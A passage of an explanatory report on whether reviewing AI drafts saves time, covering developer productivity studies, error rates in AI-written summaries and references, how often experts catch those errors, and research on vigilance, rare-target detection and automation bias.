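Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings to see how developers spent their time. When AI was allowed, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking for information, but about 9% of it reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. At those rates, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI takes 119 minutes with it, including about 11 minutes of review and clean-up and five of waiting. Even with no review or clean-up, the task would take longer with AI than without it.

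Draft quality was a large part of the problem. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and developers reported that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge of how things were done there. Reviewers can't look that knowledge up in a source document, so they have to remember it and work out whether the new code conflicts with it.

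The developers could ignore AI whenever they didn't expect it to help. In the recordings, they used it on about 84% of the tasks that allowed it. Being able to ignore AI saves time only if people can tell in advance when a draft will be bad, and even afterwards these developers couldn't tell that AI had slowed them down overall. A doctor can spot a poor draft reply at a glance, but a developer may spend half an hour on a suggestion before giving up on it.

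AI slowed the developers down more on tasks they knew well. Familiarity shortens both the time to check work and the time to do it, and the GDPval formula depends on the ratio of those times. The writers in the study by Subbiah and colleagues took minutes to rate summaries of their own stories, but they could presumably also have written a summary faster than anyone else. An author's speed at checking is therefore weaker evidence for using AI than it first appears.

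Becker and colleagues warn against applying their result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might well save time. Their experiment also used older models, mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. A follow-up by METR (2026) began in August 2025, used newer tools and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who returned from the first experiment, tasks took 18% less time when AI was allowed (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

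Neither result is statistically significant, and METR considers the data unreliable. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

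These problems mostly leave out the tasks and people that benefit most from AI, so the true saving is probably larger than measured. METR thinks AI was likely speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier. The change from a 19% slowdown to a probable speedup also fits the GDPval arithmetic, in which moderately better drafts can turn a loss of time into a saving.

Newer tools also made it harder to measure how much time a developer spends on a task. By late 2025, some developers were running several AI agents at once, or working on an unrelated task while an agent finished. For them, the hours between starting and completing a task no longer reflect how much attention it took. Because they lose almost no time waiting, most of the time they still spend on the task goes to instructing the agents and checking what they produce.

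## How many errors do AI drafts contain, and how many do experts catch?

AI drafts often contain errors, and experts miss a substantial share of them. In one experiment, three experts working together caught nearly all the summaries with easy errors but only about half of those with hard ones. The drafts' error rate is hard to measure because only errors that someone finds can be counted, and different checkers find different ones. Nobody seems to have measured what share of errors people catch in AI summaries of their own work, so the evidence comes from studies involving fellow experts, simulated patients and published papers.

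### Conclusions that grow in the summary

The largest study of errors in AI summaries of science is about overgeneralisation. Peters and Chin-Yee took 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals and collected 4,900 summaries of them from ten models. Coders marked a text as "generalised" if it stated any result as a claim about a whole category, in the present tense or as a recommendation. They marked all other texts as "restricted". A summary counted as overgeneralised if it was generalised but its source was restricted.

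Six of the newer models summarised the same 100 medical abstracts. The table gives the share of summaries that overgeneralised.

| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

Twenty of the abstracts already had a generalised conclusion, so a model could overgeneralise only the other 80. LLaMA overgeneralised 71 of them.

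Telling a model not to introduce inaccuracies backfired, except with Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they haven't tested that explanation. Temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, made more difference. Lowering it from 0.7 to zero cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%, but most people use chatbots that don't let them change the setting.

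For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries that experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The expert summaries didn't generalise significantly more than the articles did. Summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek were "nearly five times more likely" than the experts' to contain broad generalisations.

That figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference when the outcome is common. For example, the odds of generalising were 39 times as high for LLaMA's summaries of abstracts as for the originals, but after a plain request, 89 of 100 summaries generalised, compared with 20 of 100 originals, which is about four and a half times as many. The comparison with human summaries also left out Claude, whose summaries stayed closest to their sources.

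### Is a change of tense an error?

Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that the study measures wording rather than truth. An abstract is one of the most cautious parts of a paper, so almost any attempt to explain a result will go beyond it. Scientists make much broader claims in their own discussion sections, and readers expect some interpretation in a summary. Grawitch accepts that the models loosened the wording, but says the study can't distinguish an exaggeration from a reasonable inference.

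The published counts support part of this objection. The study requires a claim about a whole category to be in the present tense, so changing the tense is enough to make a restricted text count as generalised. For the four older models, the number of summaries that overgeneralised equals the number that switched from past to present tense, under every prompt. Many of those summaries also dropped a number or a limit on who the finding applied to, but the headline rates don't separate them from the ones that changed only a verb.

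The objection is weaker for full articles, which include the discussion section. The models still generalised more than the articles did, and the human experts showed that a summary can avoid this. Grawitch replies that those experts were writing for clinicians, a genre in which restraint is customary.

The strict definition is probably right for the researcher with the abstract, because abstracts are written cautiously. Even an author who would accept a change of tense has to notice it before deciding to accept it.

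### Models from 2026

Nobody seems to have published a comparable rate for the strongest models of late 2026. The abstracts that five models wrote for Liu and colleagues early in the year contained eight errors in total, with at least one in each. Grawitch tried Peters and Chin-Yee's three prompts on their own article, using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and didn't reliably see the same generalisations. Newer models may well overgeneralise less, though he tested only one article.

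AI summaries still add claims that their sources don't support. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), an annotator scored 51 clinical trial summaries by GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on several kinds of faithfulness, from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). Unsupported claims were the worst problem, with an average score of 1.55. If the annotator gave only whole numbers, at least 45% of the summaries scored 1 on this measure. The models did about equally well overall. Some of the unsupported claims may have been harmless explanations for lay readers, and a second annotator might have been more lenient.

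*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) examines a related error, where models writing code name software packages that don't exist. Five models in use in 2026 invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned, while the best model from 2024 invented 3.6%. These rates don't transfer to abstracts, because a model summarising a paper is given the text. But they suggest that models still produce plausible false names.

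Statements that an AI summary adds without support from the source are slow to check. Bednar (2025), in *GenAI summaries of articles*, lists 39 errors in GPT summaries of seven articles and five books. One summary credited an article with a point about the General Data Protection Regulation, the European privacy law, which the article never mentions. Bednar went back to the source more than three times for each error to make sure the statement wasn't there, and found this laborious even in a familiar subject. The list doesn't provide an error rate because Bednar was collecting examples and didn't try to find every error.

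### From planted errors to a detection rate

Planting errors in a draft shows what share of them a checker catches, and that share can be used to estimate how many of the model's own errors remain. Suppose a checker finds seven of ten planted errors and 14 errors made by the model. If the model's errors are about as hard to find as the planted ones, the checker has found about 70% of them too. The model then made about 14 / 0.7 = 20 errors, and about six remain.

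The estimated detection rate depends on how realistic the planted errors are. People overlook a false detail more easily when it is close to the true one, as in the Moses illusion, so crude planted errors make checkers look better than they are. Researchers also need to count false alarms, because someone who marked every sentence as wrong would catch every error.

Biro and colleagues (2025) used this method with AI-drafted replies to patients. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore and Washington area each handled 18 messages from fictional patients. Every message came with an AI draft, and four of the drafts contained errors. The researchers examined whether the physicians' edits removed the errors before they "sent" the replies.

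According to Medical Economics, all but one of the 20 physicians sent at least one reply that still contained an error, and some of the errors had serious safety implications. Each physician had four flawed drafts, so together they had 80 chances to catch an error. They missed at least 19, so they caught at most 76%. If most of them missed two or three errors, the detection rate was far lower.

The physicians had never met these patients, so they couldn't notice when a draft contradicted something they remembered. A doctor answering a real patient might catch more errors. But more than one draft in five contained an error, which may have made the physicians more alert than they would be when errors are rare.

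### Three experts and 96 summaries

In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) measured error detection without planting any errors. (Melanie Subbiah also led the study in which writers judged summaries of their own stories.) They had language models write three summaries of each of 32 short amateur stories from Reddit, 96 in total. Three freelancers then checked the summaries sentence by sentence.

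A summary counted as unfaithful if at least two of the three freelancers marked the same sentence as unfaithful. It was "easy" if all three marked the sentence and "hard" if one accepted it. Some hard errors are subtle, and others may be open to argument.

Three of the researchers, acting as experts, labelled the same summaries without seeing the freelancers' labels. At first all three agreed on only 46% of the labels. After discussing every disagreement, they had caught 13 of the 14 easy unfaithful summaries (93%) but only 11 of the 21 hard ones (52%). One expert working alone would probably have caught fewer. The experts judged whole summaries, so they may have rejected some for different reasons than the freelancers did. The work took about ten hours, or roughly six minutes for each summary of about 140 words.

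The experts also caught 19 unfaithful summaries that the freelancers had passed. With two separate sets of checkers, one can estimate how many summaries both missed. The freelancers flagged 35 and the experts 43, and 24 were on both lists. The experts therefore caught 24 of the freelancers' 35, or 69%. If they caught the same share of all the unfaithful summaries, there were about

43 / 0.69 ≈ 63

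in total, about nine of which were on neither list. This is probably an underestimate, since an error that fools one careful reader is more likely to fool another.

Another method turned up six more. GPT-4 suggested possible errors in each summary, and three new freelancers wrote down whether they agreed with each suggestion before judging the summary as a whole. One error they caught was a summary's claim that a man rejects and insults the main character. In the story, the man rejects her, but his husband insults her.

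With these suggestions, the freelancers caught 76% of the hard summaries, while the experts caught 52%. Both groups caught 93% of the easy ones. But the freelancers also rejected more summaries that the first freelancers had considered faithful. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unfaithful summaries caught and the share of faithful ones passed, was 62%, compared with 69% for the experts. For example, in one story a woman curses a man and his child suffers for it. GPT-4 objected to a summary that called the child a victim of the curse, and the freelancers wrongly agreed. The experts never saw GPT-4's suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show whether suggestions would have helped them.

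The share of the 96 summaries judged faithful depended heavily on who checked them. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, judged 97% faithful, compared with 64% for freelancers who checked sentence by sentence and 55% for experts. When Subbiah and colleagues merged the results of all the methods except Mechanical Turk and removed false alarms, only 37.5% of the summaries still counted as faithful. A published error rate may therefore be low only because the checkers weren't thorough.

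AI judges can't yet reliably determine how many errors AI drafts contain either. For *Averaging Bias* (2026), a person checked 492 sentences from 100 summaries against their sources. The best AI judge's verdicts differed from that person's on 10% to 14% of the sentences, depending on the set of summaries, and the weakest judge's differed on up to 29%.

The newer models in the STORYSUMM experiment produced unfaithful summaries less often, but a larger share of those were hard to detect. Among 33 summaries by older models, the freelancers found nine easy unfaithful summaries and six hard ones. Among 63 by newer models, they found five easy and 15 hard. At the experts' detection rates, about 11% of the older models' summaries and 12% of the newer models' would be unfaithful and go undetected. The numbers are small, and the two groups of models summarised different stories. Still, a better model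 may leave just as many errors after checking if the errors it avoids are ones people would have caught anyway.

### Fifty emergency discharge notes

An error count for AI drafts means little without one for human writing. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial comparison from a hospital in Seoul. Six emergency physicians each wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases by hand, then edited AI drafts for the same cases after an hour's break. The median time fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds, but the physicians had already worked through each case once.

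The researchers audited the 50 drafts and found six omissions and one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed the invention, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. With only six observations, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 36% to almost 100%.

For each of the six omissions, Song and colleagues checked the notes that six physicians had written manually. Of these 36 notes, 21 (58%) left out the same item as the AI draft. Without this comparison, all six omissions would look like a drawback of using AI, but the physicians would often have made them anyway.

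Song and colleagues infer that the missing items weren't critical to safety. They may be right, but six busy physicians can also all miss the same thing. The comparison is also one-sided, because it starts from what the AI left out and doesn't count what the physicians left out and the AI included. There was probably a good deal of that, since three other physicians, who didn't know which notes were AI drafts, rated the drafts 4.34 out of 5 for completeness and the manual notes 4.03. For correctness, the scores were 4.45 and 4.20. To find out whether AI drafts add errors, someone would have to search both sets of notes for every kind of error.

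The edited notes scored slightly lower than the untouched drafts on both measures, so the physicians' changes may have done some harm as well as good. The difference was no longer significant when the researchers counted only the first rating of each draft. The raters also didn't agree closely on correctness.

Other research also suggests that human records are a low standard for comparison. *For the record* cites a finding that nurses' written records omitted 50.5% of the patient problems and 20.8% of the interventions they had discussed aloud. The review also reports that AI omits less than clinicians do but invents more. If so, someone who edits an AI draft instead of writing their own has fewer gaps to fill but more false statements to remove.

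### Why omissions get through

False statements are easier to catch than omissions because they give the checker something specific to confirm or reject. A physician who reads that a patient got a splint only has to recall whether that is true. To notice a missing item, the physician has to think of it unprompted, as they would when writing a note by hand. The physicians in Seoul had often left items out of their manual notes, and someone who wouldn't have thought to write a detail down is unlikely to notice that a draft lacks it.

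The audit didn't test this directly. Song and colleagues checked whether physicians had removed the invention from the edited notes, but not whether they had added the six missing items. Researchers could delete important sentences from good drafts and compare how often experts notice the omissions with how often they notice false statements.

It is also harder to agree on what counts as an omission. *For the record* reports that when several ambient scribes drafted notes of the same consultation, only 35.8% of the statements were consistent between them. Some of that disagreement must come from mistakes, but much of it probably reflects different choices about what to include.

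The same review reports inventions in 1.47% of the sentences in AI notes and omissions affecting 3.45% of the sentences in the transcript. If inventions fall at random, a 20-sentence note has about a one-in-four chance of containing at least one. Reviewers classed 44% of the inventions and 17% of the omissions as serious enough to change a diagnosis or treatment. These figures come from earlier studies, so they may not apply to current models.

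Human review can remove most errors when they are easy to spot. In *For the record*, it reduced clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A language model's mistakes may be harder to catch because they usually read well, whereas a misheard word often turns a sentence into nonsense.

### References that don't exist

Published papers show what authors approve when nobody is testing them. Language models sometimes invent references, which should be among the easiest errors to catch because an author only has to check whether the cited work exists.

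In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched scholarly databases for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Such a search always misses some real references, for example because the software misread the title. They therefore used the failure rate from before ChatGPT as a baseline and attributed only the excess to AI.

By August 2025, AI had invented an estimated 0.21% of the references on the biology preprint server bioRxiv, 0.27% in the journal archive PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, a server for social science. If the trends continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

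The increase was mainly in papers where a small share of the references had no match, rather than in a few fraudulent papers. This suggests that authors accepted some of a model's suggestions without looking them up. Small teams and authors with few earlier publications were more likely to do this.

Authors, reviewers and editors removed few of the invented references before publication. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to publication and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

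Another audit found far fewer fabricated references. Topaz and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2026 that 2,810 papers in PubMed Central contained 4,046 of them. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that the share of papers with fabricated references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for the same archive works out to roughly one fabricated reference for every seven papers.

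The methods explain at least part of this gap. The *Lancet* audit skipped references without an identifier from the PubMed database. According to *Practical Neurology*, it also estimated how many of the flagged references were truly fabricated, but not how many fabricated ones it had missed. The audit's count is therefore a minimum. The higher estimate may include some real papers whose titles an AI tool garbled.

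Experts in AI and computing also publish papers with fabricated references. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one at three leading conferences on language processing in 2024 and 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) checked suspicious references in computing education papers by hand and confirmed 30 fabrications in 14 papers. One gave a real title and the right venue but listed prominent scholars who hadn't written the paper. Zhao and colleagues would have missed it because they looked only for titles that don't exist.

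Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the *Lancet* audit, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*.

None of this gives a detection rate for authors, because nobody knows how many invented references they removed before submitting. Some of the papers may come from paper mills, businesses that sell fake research, whose customers have no interest in checking. The references also describe other people's work, which authors know less well than their own. But tens of thousands of invented titles reached print or a preprint server, even though anyone can look up a title. Zhao and colleagues think authors more often cite real papers for claims that aren't in them. A checker has to read the cited paper to catch that kind of error.

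## Does checking get worse over time or when errors are rare?

People probably miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. There is less reason to think experts get worse at checking over a long session. Almost all the evidence comes from people watching displays or searching images. Nobody seems to have tracked the detection rate through a long session of checking AI-written summaries, or compared sessions with many errors to sessions with few.

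People can be more likely to miss something when they have been watching for it for a long time (the *vigilance decrement*), when it seldom appears (the *prevalence effect*), or when they rely on a machine that is usually right (*automation bias* and *complacency*). All of these could affect a doctor signing the twentieth AI note of the day. The researcher with the abstract has only about 15 minutes of checking to do, so fatigue should matter less than the rarity of errors and trust in the machine.

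### Long watches

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed blips on their screens more often the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked for research, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth devised the Clock Test, published in 1948. A pointer moved around a blank dial in equal steps, and the observer had to report the occasional double step. *Vigilance and Target Detection* (National Academies Press) reports that accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour, then declined more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. Later experiments found that the decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and that at least half of it happens in the first 15.

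The cause is still an open question after more than 75 years, according to Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) in *Advances in vigilance research*. The predominant account is that attention is a limited resource, and watching for rare signals is hard work that uses it up. A rival account is that the task is so monotonous that the mind wanders. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* tests a compromise called resource-control theory, in which people have as much attention as before but gradually lose control over where it goes.

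Whether checkers are exhausted or bored would matter in practice, because exhausted checkers need rest, while bored ones might do better with more varied work. People do find watching tiring. In one experiment that National Academies Press describes, self-rated fatigue rose by 120% in 40 minutes. That fits the idea that watching depletes a resource, but boredom can feel tiring too.

### Rare targets

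In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search images for a target with no time limit. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested for the same effect in radiologists at work. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of an urban hospital, so that about 1% of the cases showed cancer. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Nine months later, six of them read the same 100 cases in a laboratory and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. They read all 100 cases in about three hours, so any fatigue didn't cancel the advantage of seeing cancer often.

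The two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, since radiologists should try harder when the patients seem real. But a false alarm in the laboratory doesn't send a healthy woman for more tests, so the radiologists could be more suspicious there. The effect also doesn't always appear. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, even novices didn't miss more targets when targets were rare, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

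How often each kind of target appears may matter too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players look for 78 kinds of illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, an author who often corrects overstated conclusions in AI drafts might overlook a misnamed statistic because they have hardly ever seen one.

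### Machines that are usually right

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on how people supervise automated systems in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that complacency, or monitoring a machine too little, occurs when people have other tasks competing for their attention. In a 1993 flight simulation, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engines. Participants missed more of the system's failures when it had been consistently reliable than when its reliability had varied. They were much better at detecting failures when monitoring the engines was their only task.

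Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output instead of checking it, can occur even when the machine is often wrong, as when someone checks a poor abstract by a chatbot they trust. The prevalence effect doesn't require a machine and can occur when someone checks a nearly perfect abstract by a human co-author. When an AI draft is nearly perfect, the two effects are hard to tell apart.

Competing tasks are a bigger problem for a doctor with patients waiting than for the researcher checking the abstract, who can set aside fifteen quiet minutes.

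### Seeing less well or demanding more evidence

A checker can miss an error because it looks no different from a correct statement, or because it looks slightly odd but not odd enough to query. *Signal detection theory* separates these cases. *Sensitivity* is how well a person can tell errors from correct statements, and the *criterion* is how much evidence they need before they object.

Suppose a checker feels a certain amount of doubt about every statement. The doubt averages 0 for correct statements and 2 for errors, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Sensitivity is the distance between the averages, which is 2. The checker queries any statement whose doubt exceeds a threshold. The table shows what happens with 100 statements, ten of which are wrong.

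| Checker | Errors caught, of 10 | Correct statements queried, of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 2, threshold 1 | 8.4 | 14 |
| Sensitivity 2, threshold 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Sensitivity 1, threshold 1 | 5 | 14 |

Raising the threshold and halving the sensitivity both cut the number of errors caught from 8.4 to 5, and only the number of false alarms distinguishes the two causes. The remedy depends on the cause, because a checker with a high threshold can catch 8.4 errors again by being more suspicious and making 12 extra queries, while a checker with a sensitivity of 1 would have to query 45 correct statements to catch as many.

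People miss more targets when targets are rare, and this prevalence effect seems to come mainly from a change in how much evidence they need before reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one became stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while their ability to tell targets from non-targets didn't change significantly. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so 1.8 may be too high.

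Many vigilance decrements are also changes in the threshold for reporting a signal, according to National Academies Press. As a session goes on, people learn how rare signals are and become more reluctant to report one. Sensitivity seems to fall only in very demanding tasks, such as when signals are hard to distinguish, events come quickly, or the observer has to compare each event with something held in memory.

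A checker can sensibly demand more evidence when errors are rare. For someone with a sensitivity of 2 who wants to minimize wrong calls, the best threshold is 1 if half of the statements are wrong, about 2.1 if 10% are, and 3.3 if 1% are. At 3.3, the checker would catch only one error in ten. But minimizing wrong calls treats a missed error and a needless query as equally bad. When checking an abstract, a needless query takes a minute with the paper open, while a missed error may mislead every reader. If a missed error is 99 times as bad as a needless query, the best threshold is 1 again when 1% of statements are wrong.

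A change of threshold alone doesn't explain the mammography figures very well. On this model, it would have cut false alarms from 27% in the laboratory to about 10% in the clinic, but the clinic's rate was 20%. The clinic's radiologists may therefore also have been worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue, perhaps because they were busier. There were only 50 healthy cases, so chance could explain some of the gap.

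### Does this apply to reading a draft?

The vigilance experiments are a poor match for checking a summary because their signals disappear if the observer looks away, whereas a sentence stays on the page. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction between vigilance tasks and medical screening, where the image remains until the expert moves on. But a radiologist looks for something visible, while a person checking an abstract has to understand each sentence and compare it with what the study found.

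Comprehension could make the decline over time worse or better. In one experiment that National Academies Press describes, people who monitored three displays at once got worse from the first signal. In others, people monitored six to 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed signals throughout. An author checking from memory may also be more at risk of decline than one with the paper open, because sensitivity falls in tasks that depend on memory.

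Radiologists reading long lists of mammograms offer the best evidence on experts who set their own pace. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* followed 360 of them as they examined images from 1,069,566 women, of whom 0.82% had a cancer that screening detected. The share of cancers found didn't change detectably over the first 200 cases after a break of at least 20 minutes. A small decline is still possible. If the published odds ratio applies across all 200 cases, its confidence interval allows anything from a 21% fall in the odds of detection to a 3% rise.

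Readers in the same programme also seem to improve in one respect. NIHR's *Accuracy of staff who read mammograms doesn’t decline over time* reports that over about 40 cases they recalled fewer women for further tests without finding fewer cancers, which means their sensitivity, as signal detection theory defines it, rose.

Laboratory results are less reassuring than the clinic data. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) re-analysed six radiology experiments in which abnormal cases were unusually common, and found that detection performance declined over the session in some of them. Radiologists at work may do better because they can stop when they feel tired. If so, those who reach their 200th case without a break are the ones who were still alert, and the clinic data would not show a decline in everyone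 else.

There is much less evidence about checking text. Daneman and Stainton's proofreading experiments compared familiar with unfamiliar essays, but did not compare the beginning of a session with the end. Biro's study of AI-drafted replies to patients reports the errors physicians missed across 18 messages, but not whether they missed more towards the end.

### Checking an AI's code, task after task

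The closest thing to a record of detection across a session comes from a programming study. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people check a coding agent's work on six short tasks. The code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic test in two, and contained a silent defect that passed the test in the other two. Participants knew that the test covered only basic functions.

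Detection rose over the session, with participants fixing 28% of the silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three. By then they had practised and had seen how their first three solutions turned out. Errors were also common, as four of the six tasks contained one.

The order of the tasks mattered more. When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Seeing a failure seems to make people more careful, and a single correct task may be enough to make them less careful again. But only six people had the correct task in between, and some defects were much harder than others, with the share of participants who fixed them ranging from 8% to 75%. The difference remained significant after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty.

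Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had missed something. In 79% of the cases where they missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence in the final code 4 or 5 out of 5. They judged their thoroughness better, rating it 3.5 out of 5 on average when they missed the defect and 4.1 when they caught it. They also spent longer on tasks where they fixed the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair.

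In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) studied public records of 400 people's 11,429 reviews of AI-written code over 207 days in 2025. The average reviewer approved 30.5% of submissions in the first half of their reviews and 36.6% in the second half. Their comments didn't become shorter or less specific.

The rise could reflect growing complacency, but the coding agents may also have improved during those months, or reviewers may have learned which submissions were worth their time. More than a quarter of the reviewers became less approving. Yu and colleagues measured approvals, not missed errors, so someone would have to check the approved code for bugs to find out which explanation is right.

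### What happens as drafts improve

If the prevalence effect applies to text, then when drafts contain fewer errors, each one is more likely to get past the checker. Readers will usually still be better off. Take the mammography miss rates as a rough guide. If half of 1,000 drafts contain an error and checkers miss 12% of those, 60 flawed drafts get through. If only 1% contain an error and checkers miss 30% of those, three get through.

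Better drafts would leave readers with more errors only if the miss rate rose faster than the number of errors fell. In the experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, the miss rate became about four times as high when targets became fifty times rarer. Rarity alone is therefore unlikely to undo the benefit of a better model. However, the remaining errors may also be harder to spot, as the *STORYSUMM* experiment suggested.

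Checking is much less productive when errors are rare. In the same example, it removes 440 flawed drafts when errors are common and seven when they are rare, but a careful check takes about as long either way. People who keep finding nothing wrong have a reason to hurry.

Errors in AI summaries are not always rare yet, since all five abstracts that Liu and colleagues checked contained at least one. Serious errors are less common. In the Davis pilot, 5.3% of drafts had a potentially harmful error, which is within the 1% to 30% range that Caruso and colleagues count as low prevalence. Experiments with more frequent planted errors, such as Biro's, may therefore overstate the share of errors that people catch in practice.

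### Breaks, feedback and planted errors

The evidence that breaks help is weak, at least for radiologists. Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012), in *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, examined more than 170,000 cases read by seven people. The recall rate was 2.3% higher in the first ten cases after a break of over an hour than in the next ten. Rested readers may find more cancers, or they may only raise more false alarms. *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance* cites research in which reading without interruptions lowered the recall rate and left cancer detection unchanged, which favours the second explanation.

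British screening programmes have two people read each mammogram. If both go through a batch in the same order, they may both be tired when they reach the same cases, so giving the second reader a different order might help them find more cancers. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested this in a large randomised trial, reported in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, and found no significant difference in the number of cancers detected. This makes sense if the readers weren't getting worse as they went through a batch.

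Feedback can strengthen the prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in the criterion when people learned after every decision whether they had been right. If targets are rare, people mostly learn that there was no target, and they come to expect none. In some of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, the effect disappeared without feedback.

Looking up a statement in the paper gives an author immediate feedback, even though other feedback on a signed abstract usually takes weeks, if it comes at all. That delay might offer some protection against checking getting worse, but a careful checker who looks up 30 statements and finds them all correct still learns how rare errors are faster than someone who skims.

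Showing people more errors makes them more alert. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues in 2007 tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. Detection rose only when they inserted short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, between long stretches of rare targets without feedback. This also increased false alarms.

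Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, got a similar result on a commercial platform where people label medical images. The 290 participants looked for cancerous cells, which appeared in 20% of the images that needed labels. They also labeled test images, mixed in with the others, and received feedback on those. When 20% of the test images showed cancerous cells, individual participants missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the images that needed labels. Raising the share in the test images to 50% reduced misses but increased false alarms.

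A journal or hospital could copy this by mixing practice drafts with known errors into the real ones. The extra false alarms would add little work if each took only a minute to resolve, but checking the practice drafts would also take time. However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting planted cases didn't improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports success with feedback that exaggerates how much people miss, but checkers would presumably stop believing the feedback once they learned it was exaggerated.

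Adding checkers helps only if their judgements are combined sensibly. Epping and colleagues re-analysed an experiment in which students knew that 10% of the cells were cancerous. Individual students missed 51% of the cancerous cells, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more, because most voters were usually wrong about them. People checking an abstract can avoid this problem by opening the paper whenever any of them objects. If two checkers each missed 51% of the errors independently, both would miss only 26%. The real figure would probably be higher, because rare errors make both checkers less suspicious.

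## When does checking still pay once missed errors are counted?

An AI draft can save time and still not be worth using if the errors its checker misses do more harm than the saved time is worth. This depends on how harmful an error is and on how many errors people leave in text they write themselves. A checker who can choose how long to check should stop when another minute would prevent less harm than that minute is worth. If checkers follow this rule, better drafts at first only shorten the checking, and readers see fewer errors only once drafts are very good.

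### Adding the missed errors

The simple time test compares checking time *C* plus correcting time *F* with writing time *W*. To count errors as well, let *n* be the average number of errors in a draft, *d* the detection rate, *h* the number of errors in a text the same person writes by hand, and *L* the loss from each residual error, in minutes. If a wrong figure in an abstract costs each of 100 readers two minutes, *L* is 200. The draft pays if

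*C* + *F* + *n*(1 − *d*)*L* < *W* + *hL*.

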